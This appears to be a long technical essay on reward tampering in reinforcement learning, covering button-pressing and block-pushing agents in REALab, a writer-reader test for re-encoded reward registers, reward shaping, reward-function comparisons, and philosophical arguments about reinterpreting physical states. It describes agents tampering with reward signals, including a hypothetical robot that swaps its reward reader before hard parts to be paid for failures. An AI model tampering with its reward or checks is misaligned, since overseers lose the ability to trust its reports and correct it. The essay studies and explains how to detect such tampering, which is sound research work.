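Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Since D can't go below zero, an agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. On every layout Metoyer checked, a route that pressed the button once or twice and then reached the goal yielded at least 1.462, so the best policy tampered briefly and still did the task. The trained agents mostly acted close to randomly and kept their needs low. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that frequent relief from the button drowned out the rare reward for reaching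 the goal. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 runs succeeded.

One way to look for active tampering is to compare how often agents press a button that resets the needs with how often they press a dead one. In the set-up where agents pressed the working button on 6.1% of steps, agents with a dead button had almost stopped pressing it. In another of the four set-ups, the rates were close, at 9.6% with a working button and 8.1% with a dead one. Even a large difference is hard to interpret, because most agents with a dead button learned the task and had little reason to press it, while agents that learned nothing kept trying every action. The comparison shows that the working button changed how the agents behaved overall, but not that they pressed it to get the reward.

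### Two blocks that move together

The write-read gap would correctly stay at zero for a matched re-encoding, in which the write and read rules change together, as long as the experimenter compares reward values rather than positions. The pushed blocks come close to this case, but after the push only the read rule measured from the base block's new position, while the write rule still measured from the old one. If the designer had made the write rule follow the base block too, writing a 4 with the base block at 5 would put the offset block at 9, and the distance between them would read as 4. Both blocks would be 5 units from their usual places, but every value would be read as written. In REALab, the agent can move the blocks but can't change the rules for writing and reading, so the 2020 experiments didn't test this kind of re-encoding.

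The measure can still give a false alarm if the experimenter reads the register with the old code. In the sorting robot whose writer and reader have both swapped their voltages, the program outputs 1 for success and the wire carries 0 volts. A technician using a voltmeter and the original manual would record a reward of 0 and report a gap of 1, even though the robot's reader converts the 0 volts back to 1 for the learning system. To avoid this, the technician would have to take the observed value from the robot's own reader.

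A re-encoding can also cause a brief but real gap between the reward written and the reward read. Suppose the writer and reader both switch to the opposite sign, so that a reward of 6 is stored as a distance of −6. If they switch after the writer has stored a 6 in the old code but before the reader has used it, and nothing converts the stored value, the reader will take it as a reward of −6. The difference of 12 exceeds the threshold of 10.0, so the whole episode would count as tampering even if every later value arrived correctly.

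The effect of a persistent gap can depend heavily on the learner. Uesato and colleagues found that random movements often displaced the blocks, which added the same amount to every reading for the rest of an episode. For the approval agents, this added noise but did not change how the actions compared with one another, because all the scores shifted together. They also trained agents to imitate an expert, whose actions the register encoded as whole numbers. For these agents, a constant shift turned each demonstration into the wrong action. If the expert took action 4 and the base block had moved by 5, the register would read −1. With feedback through the blocks, one type of imitation agent earned about half as much as it did with direct feedback, and the other about a quarter.

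## When a re-encoding leaves the reward process intact

A robot that can rewire itself could change the rules for writing and reading its reward, which the agents in REALab could not do. To check whether the new rules still fit each other, we need both rules and a way to translate the old code into the new one.

### The writer-reader test

Let W be the writer's rule, which gives a register state for each outcome, and let D be the reader's rule, which gives a number for each register state. The reward for an outcome o is then

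reward for o = D(W(o))

In the sorting robot as built, W(success) is 5 volts and D(5 volts) is 1, so success earns 1.

Now let φ, the Greek letter phi, be a translation that gives each old register state a new one and never gives two old states the same new one. Mathematicians call such a map one-to-one. It has an inverse, φ⁻¹, which translates back. A matched re-encoding uses the same φ to change both rules:

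W′(o) = φ(W(o))

D′(v) = D(φ⁻¹(v))

The new writer stores the translated state, and the new reader translates a state v back before reading it. Together they give

D′(W′(o)) = D(φ⁻¹(φ(W(o)))) = D(W(o))

The translation cancels out, so every outcome gets the same reward as before. A changed process passes the test if the same φ satisfies both the writer's equation and the reader's equation.

The test was constructed for this problem and is not a published result, and its algebra is elementary. It draws on *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013), which gives an account of when a physical process, such as voltages changing in a chip, carries out an abstract one, such as adding 01 and 10. In this account, something encodes the two numbers as physical states, the hardware transforms those states, and something decodes the result. The chip is computing the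 sum if this physical route reliably leads to the same answer as the arithmetic. Designers chose the code, including that a high voltage stands for 1. But changing only the decoding can change the computation, which is what happens when only the robot's reader swaps.

Horsman and colleagues treat communication as the special case in which the message received should match the message sent. A reward register is a communication channel in this sense, where whatever writes to the register is the sender and whatever reads it is the receiver. Both must be physically present, but neither has to be human or conscious. The robot's notes about its voltages don't count as a decoder, because nothing uses them to turn a voltage into a reward.

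Applied to the five changes to the sorting robot, the test gives these verdicts:

| Change | Success | Failure | Translation φ | Reward process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 5 V → 1 | 0 V → 0 | | |
| (a) Writer and reader both swap | 0 V → 1 | 5 V → 0 | Exchanges 5 V and 0 V | Intact |
| (b) Only the reader swaps | 5 V → 0 | 0 V → 1 | None fits | Changed |
| (c) Reader always returns 1 | 5 V → 1 | 0 V → 1 | None fits | Changed |
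| (d) Wire held at 5 V | 5 V → 1 | 5 V → 1 | None fits | Changed |
| (e) Notes call 5 V "bad" | 5 V → 1 | 0 V → 0 | Leaves both voltages alone | Intact |

In (b) and (c), the writer still uses the old voltages, so φ would have to leave them unchanged. The reader would then have to stay the same too, but it changes. In (d), φ would have to map both voltages to 5 volts, so it wouldn't be one-to-one. Change (a) is a matched re-encoding, and (e) is only a relabelling.

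Change (a) can still be tampering if the designer's conditions forbid touching the wiring.

### Codes that lose resolution

Suppose the robot also earns a reward of 0.5, stored as 2.5 volts, when a part lands in the correct bin but gets scratched. The robot then replaces the wire with one that can hold only 0 or 5 volts, and its writer rounds 2.5 down to 0. A scratched part and a failure are now both stored as 0 volts, so no reader can distinguish them.

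This loss can change what the robot learns to do. Under the old code, a slow grip that always leaves a scratch earns 0.5, while a fast grip that places the part cleanly 40% of the time and otherwise drops it earns 0.4 on average. Under the new code, the slow grip earns 0 and the fast grip still earns 0.4, so the fast grip becomes the better choice.

Merging states is harmless if they carried the same reward. If the old reader turned both 4.9 and 5.1 volts into 1, a new writer can store both as 5 volts. The one-to-one requirement on φ is therefore stricter than necessary, since the new encoding only has to keep different rewards apart. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a similar rule for simplifying a causal description, which is not to merge settings that lead to different outcomes.

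No physical code is exact, so Horsman and colleagues ask only that the two routes agree to within an error ε, and they let the purpose decide how small ε must be. In reinforcement learning, small errors can add up. Suppose the learner multiplies the weight of rewards by a discount factor γ for each step into the future. If each reward is off by at most ε, the total can be off by as much as

ε / (1 − γ)

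With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1, the same as the robot's reward for a correctly sorted part.

If the error is too large, changing what the signal is supposed to mean does not make the reward process intact. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) contrasts two ways of making a physical system and its abstract description agree. Scientists correct the description until it fits the system, while people who build computers correct the device, including how it encodes inputs and represents outputs. The robot's wire should be treated like a computer, so if it turns 0.5 into 0, someone has to repair the encoding rather than declare that a scratched part was always worth 0.

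### Switching the two ends at different times

The writer and the reader may not switch codes at the same time. Suppose the writer switches first, and the robot sorts three metal parts correctly before the reader switches. The writer stores each success as 0 volts, and the reader, still using the old code, turns it into a reward of 0. If the robot's estimate for this action was 0.5 and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the latest reward, the estimate falls to about 0.36 when it should have risen to about 0.64.

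Once the reader switches, the process passes the test again, but the estimate is still too low by 0.27. Each further update for the same action removes a tenth of this error. But if the low estimate leads the robot to avoid the action, the error can last much longer.

The robot could also exploit a test that compares the process only at the start and the end. It could swap its reader just before a batch of difficult parts, collect 1 for every failure, and then swap the reader back. The process would be identical before and after, so the test has to hold for every value that passes through the register.

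The reader needs to decode each value in the code the writer used for it, but the two ends don't have to switch codes at the same instant. If a signal takes two time steps to travel down the wire, the reader should switch two steps after the writer.

### Outcomes that have never happened

Suppose the robot has only ever sorted metal and plastic. A new reward process gives the same rewards as the old one for sorting these materials, but it would give 1 for dropping a glass jar in either bin, while the old process would give 0. The robot's history of rewards is consistent with both processes.

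Beckers and Halpern found a similar weakness in an earlier definition of when one causal model is a faithful transformation of another. Under that definition, two unrelated models counted as transformations of each other if only one situation could occur in each and nobody interfered. Beckers and Halpern's first repair was to require the models to match however likely each situation is. For the robot, glass jars therefore count even if they have never turned up.

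More data about rewards can't always close the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that even the exact total reward for every course of events that can occur doesn't constrain the rewards for unreachable events. To learn those rewards, a tester would have to make the missing event possible and bring it about, for instance by giving the robot a jar, or inspect the program that computes the reward.

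But no two devices agree under every imaginable condition. One robot's wire might melt at a slightly lower temperature than another's. The tester has to state which outcomes the comparison covers, because a process can be intact over a narrow range and changed over a wider one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) allows a wide range that includes events that are impossible where an agent trains, because these events may become possible where people later use it.

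### Intervening on the wire

Two processes can also assign the same reward to every outcome but deliver it to the learner by different routes. Suppose the robot runs a second cable straight from the reward program to the learner and disconnects the old reader. The learner still receives 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, but a technician can no longer withhold the reward by holding the old wire at 0 volts.

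The second cable passes a check of outcomes and rewards alone, but it fails the reader's half of the writer-reader test. That half is an equation that must hold for every register state v, including one that a technician sets by hand, and after the rewiring the reward no longer depends on v.

A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. Holding the wire at 0 volts is an intervention because it replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. Beckers and Halpern use two models, each with two switches, to show why the choice of interventions matters. In one model the second switch copies the first, and in the other the switches are independent. The two models behave alike if an experimenter always sets both switches to the same position, but moving only the first switch would reveal the difference.

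Causal abstraction relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one of the same system through a map, τ (tau), from detailed states to simple ones. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

For the sorting robot, the detailed model contains the outcome, the voltage and the reward. The simple model replaces the voltage with the value it carries, and the reward equals that value. In the original robot, τ translates 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, and after change (a) it translates them the other way round. The two robots are therefore different physical versions of the same simple model. Putting 5 volts on the original wire is the same intervention in the simple model as putting 0 volts on the recoded wire, because both set the carried value to 1.

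No translation works for change (b). If 5 volts represents 1, the reader decodes it incorrectly, and if 5 volts represents 0, the writer encodes the value incorrectly.

Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every state of the simple model, so each reward value needs at least one voltage of its own. This rules out the code that merged scratched parts with failures. Their most restrictive definition sorts the detailed variables into groups, one for each simple variable, plus a leftover group that the simple model omits. The robot's notes belong in the leftover group. Beckers and Halpern do not discuss rewards, so applying their definitions to a reward register goes beyond what they claim.

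*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that anyone who could perform every intervention could identify the whole causal model. A tester can come close to performing every intervention on a wire with two voltages. The tester would stage a success and a failure and record the voltage each time, then hold the wire at each voltage and record the reward. A learned reward function that takes camera images has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so any real test would cover only a sample.

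The tester also has to decide whether the wire belongs in the model. Beckers and Halpern admit that which differences are inessential is partly "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who only cares which outcomes lead to which rewards could leave the wire out, and the second cable would then make no difference. But a technician who uses the wire to withhold rewards would have to include it.

### Different numbers, same ranking

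If the reader returns 2 instead of 1 for every success, the robot fails the writer-reader test. But doubling every reward also doubles every policy's total, so the best policy remains the best. Multiplying by any positive number preserves the ranking of policies in the same way. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking, unless the learner also switched to minimising the total.

Researchers often want to add rewards that help an agent learn faster, and here too the ranking can survive. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a correct drop and an extra 0.2 whenever it carries a part from far away to near the bin. It could then move back and forth and collect 0.2 on every approach without ever dropping the part. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known faults of this kind to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form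 uses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0.2 near the bin and 0 far from it, and there is no discounting, the robot gains 0.2 when it approaches and loses 0.2 when it retreats, so moving back and forth earns no net reward. With a potential of 0 at the end of the task, the final drop earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the approach and the drop together still earn 1.

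The same cancellation happens on any path. When the extra rewards are added up over T steps with discounting, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the agent starts. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that does end, setting the potential to zero in every final state removes the first term. Otherwise, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, that term depends on where the episode finishes and can change which policy is best.

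Gleave and colleagues add that any added reward other than potential-based shaping will change the best policies for some combination of original reward and environment. Without knowing more about the task, we can therefore be sure that an added reward preserves the best policies only if it is potential-based shaping.

Potential-based shaping affects a learner much like a change to its initial estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential added to its estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two also behave identically if they choose actions by a rule that ignores a constant added to all the estimates in a state, such as always taking the action with the highest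 estimate.

### When adding a constant matters

Adding the same number to every reward looks even more harmless than shaping, but it can reverse the ranking in a task that ends, as it did for the robot in the maze. Two policies, one that leaves after 2 steps and one that stays for 10, show how large the effect is:

| | Leaves after 2 steps | Stays for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −2 | −10 |
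| +1 per step, after adding 2 | +2 | +10 |

Leaving is better by 8 at first, but each unit added to the reward gives staying, the longer policy, 8 more units than leaving. Adding any constant above 1 therefore makes staying better.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, show how to add a constant to the reward without changing the ranking. They treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever, receiving a reward of 0 at each step. A constant added to the rewards before the end should also be added to those zeros. The last step before the end can include all these later additions along with its own. With a constant c and a discount factor γ below 1, the agent then receives an extra c on each ordinary step and an extra c / (1 − γ) on the final one.

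In the maze, with c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the extra reward on the final step is 20. The robot that leaves after 2 steps gets 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 in discounted extra reward. The robot that stays for 10 steps gets 2 on each of the first nine and 20 on the last, which also comes to 20 after discounting, so the constant no longer favours either policy.

Such constants can arise unintentionally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a way of learning from people's comparisons of behaviour in which the data can't determine the constant. If someone then uses the learned function as a reward in tasks of varying length, whether the agent tries to finish can depend on that arbitrary constant.

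In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can make that policy harder to find. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard methods perform much worse after such a shift, while methods that subtract the average reward are unaffected. A learner can therefore do well with one reward function and badly with another, even when both have the same best policy.

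### What equivalence leaves out

Skalse and colleagues sort reward functions into groups that give the same result for some particular purpose. How large the groups are depends on the purpose. In a fixed environment where the agent discounts future rewards, they prove the following:

| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward function that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward for every course of events | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start; any change to unreachable events |
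| Preferences among gambles over courses of events | Shaping with the same potential at every start; positive scaling; any change to unreachable events |
| The full set of best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

The last group is very broad. Suppose the robot tries to drop metal in the left bin, but its gripper slips and it succeeds only 70% of the time. The original process gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, which averages 0.7. A replacement could give 0.7 every time the robot opens its gripper over the bin, without using the camera. If it also replaced the reward for every other action with its average, each policy would keep the same expected total reward.

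The writer-reader test detects the replacement after a single failure, because the old process gives a reward of 0 and the new one gives 0.7. A comparison of best policies would show no difference until the environment changed. If the gripper wore out and succeeded only 40% of the time, the original process's average reward would fall to 0.4, while the replacement would still give 0.7. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions can give the same expected reward for every action in one environment, but differ by any amount in another wherever an action's chances of leading to each result are different from those in the first.

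Gleave and colleagues wanted a way to compare reward functions without training an agent and watching it. In one of their examples, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and looks reliable until A becomes unavailable and it goes to C instead of B.

Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, first adjusts each reward function by averages over randomly chosen states and actions, which cancels any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen range of events:

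distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is between 0 and 1. If the robot's reward depends only on whether it succeeds, doubling every reward leaves ρ at 1, so the distance is 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that two functions can have a distance of zero without having the same numerical values. Change (b), which reverses the two rewards, makes ρ equal to −1 and the distance 1. The distance is undefined for change (c), because correlation with a constant is undefined.

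Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong function, provided that the chosen range covers the events the policies lead to. A large distance doesn't imply a large loss. For example, in an environment where actions have no effect, every policy does equally well under any reward function. *STARC* (2023) criticises the guarantee for not limiting the loss relative to the total reward available. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on events unlike those in their training data, where the functions may be inaccurate.

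All these comparisons also assume that each reward function applies from beginning to end. But when a robot can change its own reader, only the policies that make the change receive the new rewards. Suppose the robot has time to sort ten parts and gets 70% of them right, which earns 7 on average. If rewiring the reader to double every reward takes as long as sorting two parts, the robot can sort only eight afterwards. It gets an average of 5.6 right and earns 11.2. The robot earns more reward for sorting fewer parts correctly, although the old and new reward functions are equivalent by every standard that ignores scaling.

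Shaping also stops being neutral if the agent can choose when to turn it on. If the task ends, rewards aren't discounted, and the final potential is zero, the total extra reward is the negative of the potential of the state where shaping starts, so the agent would gain by waiting for a state with a negative potential. But if the robot spends the same time on a matched re-encoding, it earns 5.6 instead of 7, and the difference comes entirely from the two parts it didn't sort.

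## Whether any physical state can be read as high reward

A matched re-encoding costs the sorting robot time, because it has to alter its writer and its reader. Reinterpreting the wire would cost nothing. If the robot could simply decide that 0 volts stands for a reward of 1, every failure would count as a success, and the robot would have a perfect score without touching its wiring. The reasoning behind this idea has three premises and a conclusion:

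1. What a physical state represents depends on an interpretation.
2. Some interpretation makes the agent's present state represent the highest possible reward.
3. An agent's reward is whatever its state represents.
4. Therefore, an agent can have the highest possible reward without changing anything.

If this free-reward argument is sound, tampering is pointless, because under some interpretation an agent already has any reward it could get by rewiring itself.

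The same premises also support the opposite conclusion, since one can just as easily write down an interpretation in which the present state represents the lowest possible reward. The robot can't have the highest and the lowest reward at once, so the argument needs a reason to prefer one interpretation over the other.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The first two premises come from a dispute about whether a computer program could amount to a mind. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers sets out Putnam's proof and then criticises it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

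Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore give the rock's condition in each of the seven minutes its own name, from s₁ to s₇. Now define two broader states:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

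b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock passes through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b stands for B, the rock has done what the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim with less detail. He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program.

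Putnam's method also works on the robot's wire. Suppose the robot sorts ten parts and gets the third, sixth and ninth wrong, so the wire carries 0 volts those three times. The wire's temperature and exact voltage vary slightly, so its total physical state is different each time. An observer can list all ten states and define "a reward of 1" as being in any state on the list. Under this interpretation, the robot has earned a total reward of 10 instead of 7.

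Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that such a list is too artificial to count as a physical state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection.

### Drops that did not happen

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam's rock matches the automaton on only a single run. An automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. An object carries out a rule that takes A to B only if it would move from any state that stands for A to a state that stands for B, however it had got there. The rock fails this requirement because slightly different surroundings could have sent it into some other state. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to any states the automaton doesn't reach on this run.

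The observer's list of ten wire states has the same gap. It has no entry for what the wire would have carried if the third part had landed in the correct bin. To fill the gap, the observer needs a rule that covers every voltage the wire could carry. For two voltages and two reward values, there are only four such rules, and three of them matter here:

| Interpretation | 5 V (success) | 0 V (failure) | Total for seven out of ten |
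|---|---|---|---|
| The code the reader uses | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Every voltage means 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Voltages swapped | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The fourth rule makes every voltage mean 0.

Chalmers's requirement doesn't exclude the interpretation on which every voltage means 1. That interpretation also holds for drops the robot never made, and Chalmers grants that every physical system carries out a trivial automaton with only one state. But a reward that is 1 whatever the robot does is not a reward for sorting. The swapped interpretation makes each failure worth 1, so it describes a reward for putting parts in the wrong bin. No rule for reading the two voltages gives the robot a perfect score at sorting when it has sorted only seven parts correctly.

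Requiring an interpretation to support counterfactuals doesn't rule out every strange one. Chalmers shows that Putnam's argument is easy to repair for automata without inputs. The object only needs a clock, which runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A clock can't stand in for a reward signal, because the signal has to depend on where the part landed, which is an input. But Chalmers also shows that the problem returns if the object has a memory of past inputs.

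Suppose the robot keeps a log of every success and failure. Each possible sequence of outcomes leaves the log in a different state, so an observer can assign any reward to each state. For example, the observer can let the log "success, success, failure" stand for a total reward of 3. An assignment like this also covers sequences that never happened. In Chalmers's example, once a machine that only outputs zero has a dial and an input memory, it counts as carrying out a long prime-number test that also ends in zero.

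His remedy is to describe a machine by several parts instead of one overall state. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the device, and the parts must affect one another as the description requires. For the sorting robot, one part would be the reward and another the estimate that learning adjusts. Editing the log by hand doesn't change how the estimate moves, because the learning update never reads the log, so the log isn't the reward register. Holding the wire at 0 volts does lower the estimate, so the wire passes this test.

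A device could still satisfy these conditions just by keeping records, if each part stored the complete state of every part at every step. But with three parts, the records would triple in size with each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original size. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system works this way. He thinks that even an imaginary one shouldn't count, but leaves open how to rule it out.

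In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the trace, or sequence of states, of a given program running on a given input. Bishop uses this to argue that no account of what a system's states do can explain feelings or visual experiences. A trace is not enough to show whether a reward process is intact, because a working reader and one that always returns 1 produce the same trace until the robot makes a mistake.

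### What the reader does with a voltage

The third premise, that an agent's reward is whatever its state represents, has the most serious problem, because "represents" is ambiguous. It can mean that someone could describe the state in a certain way, or that part of the machine responds to the state in a certain way.

If "reading" a state as high reward means that an observer describes it that way, any state can be read as high reward, but the description doesn't change the number returned by the component that reads the agent's reward. If it means that this component converts the state into a reward, the state does determine the reward, but a new interpretation requires a new component. The argument that the agent can have maximal reward without changing anything uses the first meaning in its first two premises and the second in its third. No single meaning makes all three premises true and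 supports the conclusion.

A technician can check whether a supposed reinterpretation has had any effect. Suppose the robot's estimate for an action is 0.5, and the action puts a part in the wrong bin. If the estimate still falls to 0.45 after the robot has "decided" that 0 volts means 1, the decision has not affected learning. If the estimate rises to 0.55, there has been a physical change in the reader or the update, which the technician can look for.

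More advanced robots might consult their own notes when they plan. If such a robot wrote down that 0 volts was good, it might start aiming for the wrong bin. The note would then be part of the machinery that chooses actions, and a technician could observe the effects of changing it. But the note still wouldn't raise the reward, because it would change the robot's plans without changing the part that reads the voltage as reward. The robot's estimates would fall with every failure.

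Searle observes that carburettors and thermostats are defined by their physical effects, which is why nobody says that a carburettor can be made out of pigeons. Computers, he argues, are defined by the assignment of 0s and 1s, which always depends on an observer. He concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that every wall runs every program, but he thinks computation would still depend on an observer. A reward signal in a learning machine is more like a carburettor, since engineers can identify it by its effect on what the machine does next.

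The same approach can work for computation in general. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, proposes identifying computational states by their functional properties, which can be specified by explaining the mechanism, without mentioning meaning. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, describes such a mechanism in terms of digits, which are discrete physical units, and processors, which transform them in a regular way. In the sorting robot, 4.9 and 5.1 volts are the same digit if the reader responds to both in the same way, while 0 volts is a different digit. For a reader that always returns 1, all voltages are the same digit. Which voltages count as the same digit therefore depends on how the reader is built, and an observer can't change that by renaming them.

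### One gate, two truth tables

Even a complete account of what a mechanism does can leave open which function it computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, illustrate this with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. Its output is high, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts, only when both inputs are high. Otherwise it is low, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts. Engineers usually write 1 for high and 0 for low, but they could do the reverse:

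| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high is read as 1, and OR if high is read as 0. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. According to Fresco and colleagues, the engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

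Fresco and colleagues argue that only part of this description is a free choice. They call a table of physical inputs and outputs a grounding function, and a version with symbols in place of the voltages a labelling. A proposed grounding function is a scientific hypothesis that voltmeter readings can refute. If it weren't, they warn, any object could compute anything. The choice between the two labellings is free, because no measurement on the gate favours either one.

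Some functions stay the same when the two symbols are exchanged. A NOT gate still turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A wire that passes its voltage along unchanged, such as the robot's reward wire, also copies its signal under either labelling. But you can't tell from measurements on the wire alone whether 5 volts stands for success or failure.

Dewhurst accepts that the gate's voltages don't determine whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate, but thinks we can identify its computation by those voltages without specifying a logical function. For instance, the gate differs from one whose output is high when at least one input is high. We could easily tell the two apart in the same circuit, although either could serve as an AND gate in some other circuit.

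Fresco and colleagues object that, under this solution, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would no longer compute the same function, and neither would two electrical gates that used different voltage ranges. Dewhurst admits that the view, taken to its extreme, might make no two physical systems computationally equivalent. It also gives the wrong result for rewards. A robot whose writer and reader have both swapped their voltages passes the writer-reader test and learns exactly as before, but under this view it would be a different computing device.

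Dewhurst also discusses a more complicated gate, which the philosopher Oron Shagrir described in 2001. It distinguishes low, middle and high voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in all other cases. The gate computes AND if an observer groups middle with low and calls both 0, and OR if the observer groups middle with high and calls both 1. Shagrir concludes that identifying the computation requires knowing what task the device performs.

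How a learner updates its estimates can settle some questions about which voltages to group as the same reward, without reference to a task. In the version where the sorting robot also earns 0.5, stored as 2.5 volts, for a scratched part, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a clean drop, stays at 0.5 after a scratched part, and falls to 0.45 after a failure. An observer who used only two reward values, grouping the scratched part with either the clean drop or the failure, could not predict all three updates.

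### Maximising reward and minimising cost

The gate's ambiguity has a counterpart in learning. Control engineers often describe a machine as minimising a cost where reinforcement learning researchers would describe it as maximising a reward, and both descriptions can fit the same machine.

Let R be the sorting robot's reward for a drop and Q its estimate of how well an action pays. Now define a cost and an estimated cost:

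C = 1 − R

K = 1 − Q

Substituting these into the learning update gives

new K = K + 0.1 × (C − K)

This has the same form as the original update. The action with the highest estimated reward is also the action with the lowest estimated cost, so both descriptions predict the same behaviour:

| | As a reward maximiser | As a cost minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Success | reward 1 | cost 0 |
| Failure | reward 0 | cost 1 |
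| Estimate after a failure, starting from 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Chooses the action with the | highest estimate | lowest estimate |
| Total for seven correct parts out of ten | 7 | 3 |
| Best possible total | 10 | 0 |

The robot always sorts ten parts, so the constant 1 in the formula for the cost can't change which policy is best.

Nothing inside the robot shows that it is maximising rather than minimising. A memory cell that holds 2 volts for one action and 3 volts for another could store estimated rewards or estimated costs, depending on how we describe the part that compares the voltages. But changing the description doesn't give the robot any more reward. Failures are just as bad under the new description, and the robot is still three parts short of the best possible total.

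An observer is also free to relabel the signal only if they change the rest of the description to match. If they call 0 volts a high reward, they must say that the robot minimises its reward. If they still call it a maximiser, they will wrongly predict that it does more of whatever leads to failures.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, found a related symmetry in a formal measure of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter measure scores an agent by the rewards it would collect across a vast range of environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Alexander and Hutter also included negative rewards, as punishments. They proved that, for suitable encodings of the environments, the measure is symmetric about zero. If one agent scores x, and a second behaves as the first would if every reward had the opposite sign, the second scores −x.

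An agent that ignores rewards therefore scores 0, since reversing their signs doesn't change its behaviour and zero is the only number equal to its own negative. An agent that read every signal as the maximum reward would behave the same whatever rewards its environment sent, so it would also score 0, however high the rewards it read.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

We know which part of the sorting robot reads the wire, but a trained neural network has no part labelled as the reader. Each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers have to work out what they encode. They often use causal abstraction, which maps the network, as the detailed model, to a proposed algorithm, as the simple one. The researcher supplies the map, so Putnam's problem can arise again.

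*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about neural networks that closely resembles Putnam's claim about rocks. The paper studies alignment maps, reversible functions that convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in a proposed algorithm. To test this assignment, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

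The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all strings of text are.
- Each input puts every layer into a different state, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

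Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map, as long as the researcher only inserts values that real inputs can produce. The algorithm can match even if it computes its answer in a completely different way from the network.

The second assumption resembles the input memory used to repair part of Putnam's argument. If every input produces distinct activations in a layer, a complicated enough map can be used to identify which inputs the researcher combined and select activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, because the map requires perfect information about the activations and the rest of the network.

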